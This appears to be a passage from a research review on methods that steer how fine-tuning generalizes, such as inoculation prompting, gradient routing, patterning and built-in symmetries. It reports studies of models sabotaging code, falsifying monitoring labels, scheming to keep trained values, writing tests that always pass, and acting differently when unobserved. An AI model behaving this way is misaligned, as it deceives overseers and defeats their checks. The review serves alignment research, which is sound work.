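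Even the better methods did not fully give the model the intended character. After reading the constitution documents, a model still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and so did Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehaviour on the agentic misalignment tests, but models have continued to misbehave in other settings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July, describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI.

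### Fine-tuning as a choice between characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for many of these results. To predict text well, a language model has to learn to imitate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. On this account, fine-tuning mostly selects and refines one of these characters, or *personas*, which then speaks as the assistant. In the strictest version, each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character is speaking, and fine-tuning updates the model's probability for each character roughly as Bayes' rule would.

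Emergent misalignment illustrates this. Suppose a pretrained model's odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to write insecure code that nobody asked for. Three examples of such code make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. A malicious character would also behave badly in other settings. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might have written it, so the odds would hardly move. Models trained on the same code with such a request do avoid the wider misalignment.

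By the same calculation, documents that multiplied the careful programmer's odds by 100 would delay the reversal by only two examples. This limit may be why the good documents used by Tice and colleagues did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Some of the evidence comes from a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger as emergent misalignment developed. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changes how much the model misbehaves. Statements about a character can also change a model's behaviour without any demonstrations. After one model was trained on statements that an AI called Pangolin replies in German, it replied in German when told to act as Pangolin.

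Marks and colleagues think training tends to reuse characters because imitating a goal-directed person, which the model can already do, is a simple way to do what fine-tuning requires. If they are right, counting arguments about scheming should be based on the characters people write about rather than on all possible aims. Claude 3 Opus's scheming is consistent with this, since it protected the harmless character that training had given the model.

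This account may be incomplete, because fine-tuning might also create goals that do not belong to any character, and documents about well-behaved AI might have no effect on those goals. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a request for help with mass poisoning. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version usually gave the two results about equal chances. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's predictions even when the assistant was not speaking.

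Marks and colleagues do not think this kind of evidence settles the question. They expect that much longer fine-tuning would give a model more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character, but they did not notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when the amount of fine-tuning grew substantially.

### How much can one predict before fine-tuning?

If the starting model decided how fine-tuning generalizes, measurements made before fine-tuning should predict behaviour after it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with versions of Qwen2.5-32B that they fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. They used the internal activity that each test prompt produced before this fine-tuning to predict how well-aligned the answers to that prompt would be afterwards.

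The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation from prompt to prompt. The pretrained model's own scores also correlated weakly with the later ones, at about 0.3 on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the starting model decided everything, fine-tuning it on different bad datasets would produce nearly the same pattern of scores, and it did not. Their result also concerns which prompts bring out bad behaviour in a model that has already learned it, so it doesn't show how to predict whether a model will learn it.

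In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked how training a model on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model, each on a single value, and measured how the copies behaved when values conflicted. They tried to predict these effects from the similarity between pairs of values.

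Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless for predicting how they change together, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual effects. A measure based on the starting model's internal activity when it applied each value reached 0.45, while the best that any measure of this kind could achieve was about 0.89. What a model has learned about values therefore affects how they change together, but people who write a constitution or a set of training documents can't see these connections by reading the list of values, because two values that sound unrelated may be closely connected inside the model. The connections were similar in all four models, so it may be possible to map them once and reuse the map.

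### Broad improvement without special documents

Fine-tuning can also generalize widely without any preparatory documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. In one conversation, a user asks for a quick firmware update to hundreds of warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer gives the least risky way to do it and states the risk that remains.

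These conversations, with rewards for good conduct, made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and standard training data made up the rest. A comparison model trained only on standard data, using the same amount of computation. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams had mostly designed for other purposes. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while 3 tests showed a significant decline. Scores rose by 9.1 percentage points on average.

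Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the added conversations to health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception. On coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained on conversations from all 12 areas but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests in that comparison. The improvement therefore came from the rewards and not just from the subject matter. In OpenAI's midtraining test, by contrast, good and bad documents often had similar effects.

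This result limits what the documents can explain, but it doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. The compared models had the same starting point, so the experiment could not measure the effect of pretraining. Pretraining may have taught the model that someone who is honest about medicine is usually honest about code, in which case rewards for one kind of honesty would also encourage the other. To test this, someone would have to repeat the reinforcement learning on models first trained on different documents.

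Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see whether the good behaviour would last. The model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while a comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so a long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some or all of the same protection.

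## Can training be adjusted so that the intended solution is easier to reach?

Besides choosing what a model reads before fine-tuning, a designer can change how it learns from its training examples. The most direct way is to add examples that separate the intended solution from the unintended one, like the star in a moon's corner. But such examples may be unavailable, or nobody may know how to label them. Several newer methods therefore work with data that both solutions fit, or even with data that demonstrate the unwanted behaviour.

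### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like (()()), and were labeled true. The rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labeled false. A model could get every training string right by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. The two rules disagree on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, and the researchers kept these out of the training data.

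Every model correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds. On strings like ))((, most models either counted the brackets or checked their nesting. A small third group, all with a single layer, used only the first bracket. These models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was a remnant of early training, which the models had learned to suppress only on the kinds of string they trained on.

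Ordinary training settings did not reliably control whether models learned the nesting rule or the counting rule. Models with one layer never learned to check the nesting, and models with two layers did so more often than models with three. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, favoured nesting in two-layer models and counting in the others.

### Reweighting examples that both rules get right

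When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. The coefficient depends on the mix of training examples, so changing the mix can change the odds of each solution even if both get every example right. Wang and Murfet call the deliberate use of this effect *patterning*.

For each solution, they start from trained models that follow it, explore nearby parameter settings, and record how the loss on each example varies with the average loss. From this they calculate the example's *susceptibility*, an estimate of how much the solution's coefficient would change if the example counted slightly more. For small changes,

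dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the examples' weights, dμ lists the resulting changes in the coefficients, and χ is a table of susceptibilities with one row per solution and one column per example. Inverting the relation gives the weights that should produce a chosen change:

dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

Many sets of weights would have the same effect on two coefficients, and χ⁺, the pseudoinverse of χ, picks the smallest. The answer is especially simple when the two rows are equally long and at right angles, meaning that the products of their entries add up to zero. Each example's weight then changes in proportion to its susceptibility at the unwanted solution minus its susceptibility at the intended one. Here is a case with invented numbers, where nesting is the intended rule:

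| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility at nesting | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Susceptibility at counting | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Counting minus nesting | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| Change in weight | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

These weights lower the coefficient for nesting by 0.9 and raise the one for counting by 0.9, so both changes favour nesting.

To apply the idea to brackets, Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training strings on models that counted and on models that checked the nesting. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), would be correctly nested without the two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them to the training data should make the nesting solution more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones partway through the string. Adding these should make the counting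 solution more complex. Both rules classify both types as false, so the added strings are consistent with either rule.

They then replaced many of the ordinary false strings with new strings of one type, and trained 100 models on each version and on the original data. In the results, a model that always checks the nesting would score 1, and one that always counts would score 0:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on strings like ))(( |
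|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted. They raised the coefficient for nesting, left the one for counting nearly unchanged, and drove all 100 models to counting. The "almost equal" strings moved the models towards nesting, but they did so by lowering both coefficients, nesting's more than counting's, instead of raising the one for counting as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes.

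Changing the training data clearly succeeded in eliminating nesting, but if nesting is the intended rule, the attempt to promote it still left about half of the answers wrong. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to "almost equal" strings being more common in the original data, so adding more of them changed less. Since they compared only these three training sets, we can't tell whether equally rare strings chosen by intuition would have worked as well. The mixed outcomes also show that gradient descent does not follow the Bayesian formula exactly. Under that formula, with 200,000 strings, a difference of one unit between the coefficients would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1, so nearly all the models should agree unless the coefficients are almost equal.

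The same method also influenced a language model with 3 million parameters. Its susceptibilities linked phrases that repeat earlier text to an *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that continues such repetitions. Giving those phrases no weight in training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them four times the usual weight made it form earlier and often with more heads. This is less surprising than the bracket result, because the circuit's function is to predict those phrases.

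The amount of computation required is one obstacle to patterning larger models. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed to train a model efficiently grows with the square of its size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of its components grows in proportion to its size.

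A harder problem is that patterning requires a trained example of each solution. Wang and Murfet could tell which models counted brackets because they had strings like ))((, but anyone with such strings could add them to the training data instead. Patterning would be most useful against a deceptive model that recognizes when it is being trained. No added example would expose such a model, but a different mix of training data might still make the deceptive solution more complex. Someone would first have to obtain a model like this and know that it was deceptive. Wang and Murfet propose using patterning against misaligned solutions only as a future application.

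### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning examples often teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. With *inoculation prompting*, the designer guards against the habit by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing it before anyone uses the model. This works in the same way that a user's request for insecure code prevents wider misalignment.

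In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the prompts for the Spanish answers included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

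Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. In a two-way choice, each example pushes the model's log odds towards the answer it shows by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose p is 0.001 for Spanish without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.999 to 0.05, which makes the push towards Spanish about a twentieth as strong, while the push towards capitals stays the same.

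An experiment with invented associations gives this account some support. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to write in capitals, and they could not explain why.

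The method also worked on broader traits. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habits, probably because the instruction described general malice and not those habits.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate study also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others never did. The test data reversed this pattern. Adding an instruction that described the pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy otherwise lost to the shortcut. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

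Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on programming solutions that cheated by fitting only the visible test. When the training prompts included instructions to cheat, the model later solved more problems honestly and cheated less than it did after ordinary training. Two of the four instructions made it better than it had been before fine-tuning, although every training solution cheated. The researchers think it could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions.

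A designer can estimate which instruction will work by checking how strongly each one brings out the behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with later success at between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untuned model did not follow the instructions, so the check gave no information. The effect of wording can be hard to predict. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Preliminary results also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

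These two studies used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples. For reinforcement learning, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by MacDiarmid and colleagues from training a production model, where inoculation led to a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment caused by cheating. During reinforcement learning, the instruction can also make a model try cheating more often, because the model generates its own examples.

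### Behaviour that comes back

Inoculation may leave the unwanted behaviour in the model and tie it to a context. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could fairly easily bring back misalignment in models they had inoculated. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested became more willing to follow instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour.

Prompts can also trigger the behaviour without asking for it. Riché and colleagues found that an inoculated model could misbehave when its system prompt said "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", or when the prompt resembled the original only in structure. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the effect in a variant that uses an invented word to mark the training context. Without a cue, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on familiar kinds of test and 0.17 on unfamiliar ones.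 A prompt that mentioned quarantine raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised them.

After inoculation prompting, the wording of a prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state under each prompt with its state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted the return of the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

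These triggers matter for safety because ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts from one that has lost the bad habit. They also suggest that part of inoculation's apparent success may come from using different prompts in training and testing, though not all of it, since irrelevant instructions worked much worse. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers by giving the fixed instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get varied prompts, including ones that negate the instruction, so the model sees good behaviour in similar contexts.

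### Supplying the behaviour as removable weights

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and attach it to the model. They then train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first supplies the unwanted trait. Before deployment, they remove the first adapter and keep the second.

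An adapter can supply behaviour that no prompt would bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its place in the word. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher failed as an inoculation because the model could not follow it. With an adapter trained on the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in this training. Adapters also worked against hate speech, which the model refused to produce on request.

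The adapter can be trained on a different kind of data from the main training. In six set-ups, adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as those trained on matching ones. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait was much less effective, and one with random weights had almost no effect.

Riché and colleagues searched for accidental triggers in three set-ups and detected none added by the basic adapter. An automated search in two of these set-ups also found none, which they call weak evidence. However, the model learned less of the desired trait with the basic adapter than with inoculation prompting. Variants that let training weaken the adapter preserved more of that trait but brought back some triggers. Averaged over nine set-ups, the adapters offered better trade-offs than the alternatives, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

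### Removing a concept or adding it

Another approach works directly on the model's internal activity. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a direction in that activity that represents the unwanted concept. If a is the activity at some point in the network and v is a direction of length 1, training uses

a′ = a − (a · v) v

in place of a. The new activity has no component along v, so the model can't use that direction to reduce its loss, and the gradient can't strengthen it. If several directions represent the concept, the method removes them all.

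*Preventative steering* instead adds a direction for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, so it relies on the same effect as inoculation. In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, preventative steering achieved better trade-offs on average than concept ablation. Steering succeeded on two of the three traits that prompts could not bring out, while ablation did only slightly better on them than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. Ablation may do worse because a model can still learn the trait through other directions when the known one is blocked. These results come from a team testing its own alternative on tasks it chose.

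### Choosing where a model learns

*Gradient routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses labels on the training data to control which parameters each example can change. It multiplies parts of the gradient by weights that depend on the example. If the weight for one part of the network is zero, the example can't change the parameters behind that part, though the whole network is still used to produce the answer. After training, the designer can delete the part that learned from the unwanted examples.

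The researchers tested gradient routing on an agent in a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the trainers could see which object it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. Ordinary training penalized the agent for reaching the ghost in observed episodes, so it learned to avoid ghosts in those episodes and go to nearby ghosts in the others. With gradient routing, one module learned from observed visits to diamonds and another from observed visits to ghosts. When the trainers could check 5% of the objects, the diamond module did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking.

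Deleting a region can remove more than what the labelled examples cover. In a language model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to one region and then deleted it. After some repair and a brief attempt to teach the subject again, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology text relevant to weapons, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. With the 20 words left out of the measurement, the increase on the biology text was still 0.171. The proposed explanation, which Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*, is that once a region has features for a subject, it handles related examples too, so training puts less pressure on other regions to learn them. The method was sensitive to its settings, and deletion often harmed abilities that the designers wanted to keep.

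*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. This gave a better trade-off than filtering out the biology articles and was more robust to labelling errors. Unlabelled biology articles mainly changed the parameters reserved for biology, as expected from absorption.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to cheating that a monitor catches only some of the time. They added two adapters to a language model, one to keep and one to delete. Answers that the monitor flags update only the adapter to be deleted, and all other answers update both. The monitor never affects the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding its cheating from the monitor.

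In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target. It wrote both a solution and the code to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using that trick but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it used the first trick in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the second adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's rate of honest solutions was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With two adapters but no routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers.

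The undetected tricks never became common during routed training, probably because the model was already earning the reward through the detected one. That explanation doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B imitated a fixed set of programming attempts. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the labels identified only a fifth of those. When the researchers told the model trained with routing to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated about 30% of the time. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that refusing such an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the instruction, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, so routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

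Routing fails if what the second adapter learns from detected cheating does not also cover undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of this effect, called absorption, in their own experiments, and they deliberately chose monitors with simple blind spots. The model may also store useful skills in the adapter that the designers delete. To limit this, they trained the first adapter alone on some of the data, preferably tasks without opportunities to cheat. When they skipped this step in six small test environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them.

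### What the designer has to know

The methods ask for different knowledge of the unwanted solution:

| Method | What the designer must have | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Trained models that follow each solution | Very costly, and the predicted mechanism can be wrong |
| Inoculation prompting | A description the model can act on | Related prompts can bring the behaviour back |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait alone | The model may learn less of the desired trait |
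| Concept ablation | An internal direction for the concept | It did worse on average than adding the trait |
| Gradient routing | A monitor that catches some cases | Deletion can remove useful skills or miss other forms of the behaviour |

A description is usually the easiest of these to obtain, but the designer has to have noticed the problem. Wichers and colleagues could describe the ambiance shortcut because they had built it into the data. Gradient routing can work with vaguer knowledge, since a monitor that detects one way of cheating may help remove others that nobody has thought of. The method still needs some flagged cases, which the monitor has to detect from the model's behavior during training.

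The monitor would have nothing to flag if a deceptive model behaved perfectly in training. A designer could still describe deception in a prompt, train an adapter to deceive, or look for an internal direction that represents deception. But the fine-tuning experiments tested these tools on data that displayed the unwanted trait, where supplying or blocking the trait changes how well the model fits the data. If honest and deceptive models would give the same training answers, it is unclear whether the tools would affect which one training produces.

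## Can the model space be built to exclude unintended solutions or to make every model readable?

If an honest model and a deceptive one would give the same answers on the training data, a designer could try to exclude the deceptive one from the model space. Alternatively, the designer could use a space in which people can read any model that training produces and see any deception in it.

A *hard restriction* excludes a model by giving it a prior weight of zero, which stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the data. A *soft preference* only lowers the weight, so a model that starts at one in a billion can still reach even odds after about 30 bits of evidence in its favour. Wilson's example is the convolutional network, which is a fully connected network with most connections removed and many of the rest forced to share a value. A soft version keeps every connection but penalizes the ones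 a convolutional network lacks, along with differences between values that it would force to be equal. Training can then depart from the convolutional design if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Building in a symmetry

The best-understood hard restrictions use symmetry, meaning a change to the input that has a known effect on the right answer. A network f is *equivariant* to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

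f(gx) = g f(x)

In other words, rotating the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then rotating its output. If the output should not change, as with the label of a picture, the condition becomes f(gx) = f(x), and the network is *invariant*. A network that is invariant to shifts in position cannot represent the corner rule for stars and moons.

Suppose a spring ties a puck to a peg at the centre of a table, and a model has to predict the force on the puck from its position (x, y). A simple model predicts the force (ax + by, cx + dy), where a, b, c and d are adjustable numbers. If a quarter turn of the position must produce a quarter turn of the force, then d = a and b = −c, so only two numbers are free, and one measurement determines both. If the puck is 1 cm east of the peg and the force is 2 units west, then a = −2 and c = 0, and the model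 predicts a pull of 2 units towards the peg from 1 cm away in any direction. Without the restriction, the same measurement leaves b and d undetermined, so the model could predict any force for a puck north of the peg.

The usual alternative is *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) notes that a built-in invariance holds for any setting of the weights, whereas augmentation only encourages it on the training distribution. In its tests of two-layer networks, augmentation alone failed to reach a target that the network with built-in invariance reached. The gap closed when the augmented network also averaged its answers over all transformed versions of each test input, which imposes the symmetry directly.

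Some networks learn symmetries more readily than others. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained small, plain networks on a limited range of orientations, and more data did not close the gap on orientations outside that range. But Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, found that a small transformer learned to ignore rotation, shifts and changes of scale in three-dimensional shapes, even beyond its training range. It struggled with transformations that change angles, such as shears. Attention can compare points through quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, which gives a transformer an easy way to learn this symmetry without a built-in restriction.

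### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Restricting a network to respect symmetries may be unnecessary if large networks learn them on their own. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated collisions and other interactions between rigid bodies. The equivariant network did better than the ordinary one at every compute budget tried, although with enough passes through the data, augmentation made up for the ordinary network's need for more examples.

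Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with compute. They trained four types of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. For each type, the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation:

| Network | How it treats rotation | γ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
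|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

They also tried a soft preference, penalizing the unrestricted network for errors on five rotated copies of each example. γ stayed about the same, but the computation increased sixfold. They tested only one simple penalty, and each network had to fit on a single graphics processor.

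The restriction probably accounts for only part of the difference in the table, because giving eSEN more detailed features also raised its γ while the symmetry requirement stayed the same. Some of the benefit therefore comes from what the network can represent within the restricted space.

Practice has partly moved away from built-in equivariance. AlphaFold 2 had it, but AlphaFold 3 replaced it with data augmentation, as Santos-Escriche and colleagues note. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) shows that an unrestricted transformer can also handle the kind of task that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied. In fluid simulation, *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) found equivariance most useful for small models with little data and less important for very large models. One reason to avoid exact equivariance is that it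 can make networks harder to train, according to *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial that calls for more systematic comparisons with augmentation.

### When the restriction is wrong

A digit classifier that ignores half-turns can't tell a 6 from a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives the minimum error that such a mistake causes. An invariant classifier has to give every rotated version of an input the same label, so its best option is to choose the most common correct label and get the rest wrong. Suppose 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data, and each 6, turned upside down, is a 9 that is equally likely to appear. The classifier will get at least 10% of all digits wrong, no matter how much data it trains on.

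The damage can be worse for agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) describes a robot-control task in which the camera image was randomly reflected while the correct action stayed the same. An agent built to reflect its actions along with the image barely learned, while an ordinary convolutional network still learned a useful policy. Errors can also spread beyond where the symmetry fails. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a grid world in which fixed obstacles broke the rotational symmetry, and the resulting errors in the agent's estimates of future reward spread to the surrounding squares.

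A soft preference for symmetry avoids much of this. Wilson cites a method that often matched a hard restriction when the symmetry was exact and did significantly better when the symmetry was approximate or absent. A hard restriction would still work better against an unwanted model that fits all the data.

Nobody knows how to write a restriction for that case. "Does what we meant" doesn't specify an operation with a known effect on the right answer, as a rotation does. If we had an operation g that turned every training situation into a matching real one, requiring f(gx) = f(x) would exclude any model that behaves well only in training. But g would have to change every cue that such a model could use to recognize training, including the date and the news, and a model that ignored all of these cues would be useless for many tasks.

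Cruder restrictions could also remove the intended model. For example, a ban on modelling what people believe would exclude the human simulator in the diamond vault example, but it might also exclude any reporter that can understand what people mean by their questions.

### Search and design

A designer could choose a model space in which people can understand every model, instead of trying to exclude the bad ones. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes *search*, which tries many candidates and returns the one with the best score, from *design*, in which engineers develop a product and an explanation of it together.

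Suppose someone needs to sort lists of whole numbers without making a mistake. They could train a neural network and test it on a million lists, but there would always be longer lists and larger numbers they hadn't tried. If they wrote a sorting program instead, they could check each part and work out why it sorts every list correctly.

In Flint's account, a programmer alternates between adding code and reorganizing it into parts, each with a description short and accurate enough for others to rely on. Requiring such descriptions rules out many programs that would work but that nobody could follow. A search that scores only performance does not exclude those programs, which far outnumber the readable ones. Its result is also difficult to explain afterwards, because a short, accurate explanation may not exist. Flint would like to automate design so that it can compete with search as computing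 power grows.

A more modest approach keeps search but limits it to models with readable parts. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because many models score nearly as well as the best one on a finite dataset, and some of these are likely to be readable, such as a short list of if-then rules. The argument is most convincing for tables in which each column means something to people. For photographs or text, it is much less clear that any model simple enough to read at a glance comes close to the best score.

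### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* reaches its answer through concepts that people have named. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a network in which one part predicts a value for each concept and a second part predicts the answer from those values alone. Training uses labels for both the concepts and the answers. A model for birds might first estimate the wing colour and beak shape and then name the species, so a person could correct a mistaken wing colour and see how the answer changes.

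Naming a concept does not ensure that the network learns it as intended. If a model had to classify stars and moons by first predicting whether each object "has points", it could still make that prediction from the object's corner, because in the training pictures only the objects in the stars' corners have points. The training pictures therefore leave the concept ambiguous in the same way that they left the answer ambiguous.

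Even a concept that the network predicts accurately can carry other information, a problem known as *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for the correct answer, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A value of 0.90 and one of 0.99 both tell a reader that the person is probably young, but the second part of the network can use the difference as a signal. More formally, there is leakage about the answer when

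I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the network's prediction of it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 reduces leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But ten such concepts can still encode any of 1,024 messages, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning, notes that a weaker form of leakage remains.

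A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, with one training run for each. The standard type scored 0.052 for leakage of information about the answer, and another type scored 0.002. That type scored so low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that many concept models deliberately include a bypass that carries information beyond the listed concepts to the answer, because accuracy can fall substantially without one. The restricted space therefore still contains a competitive model only if people have listed enough concepts. If they haven't, a bypass restores the accuracy by letting through information that nobody has named.

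The largest recent attempt to apply this idea to language has the same difficulty. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports training on 1.35 trillion tokens and performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 learned without labels, and a remainder for everything else.

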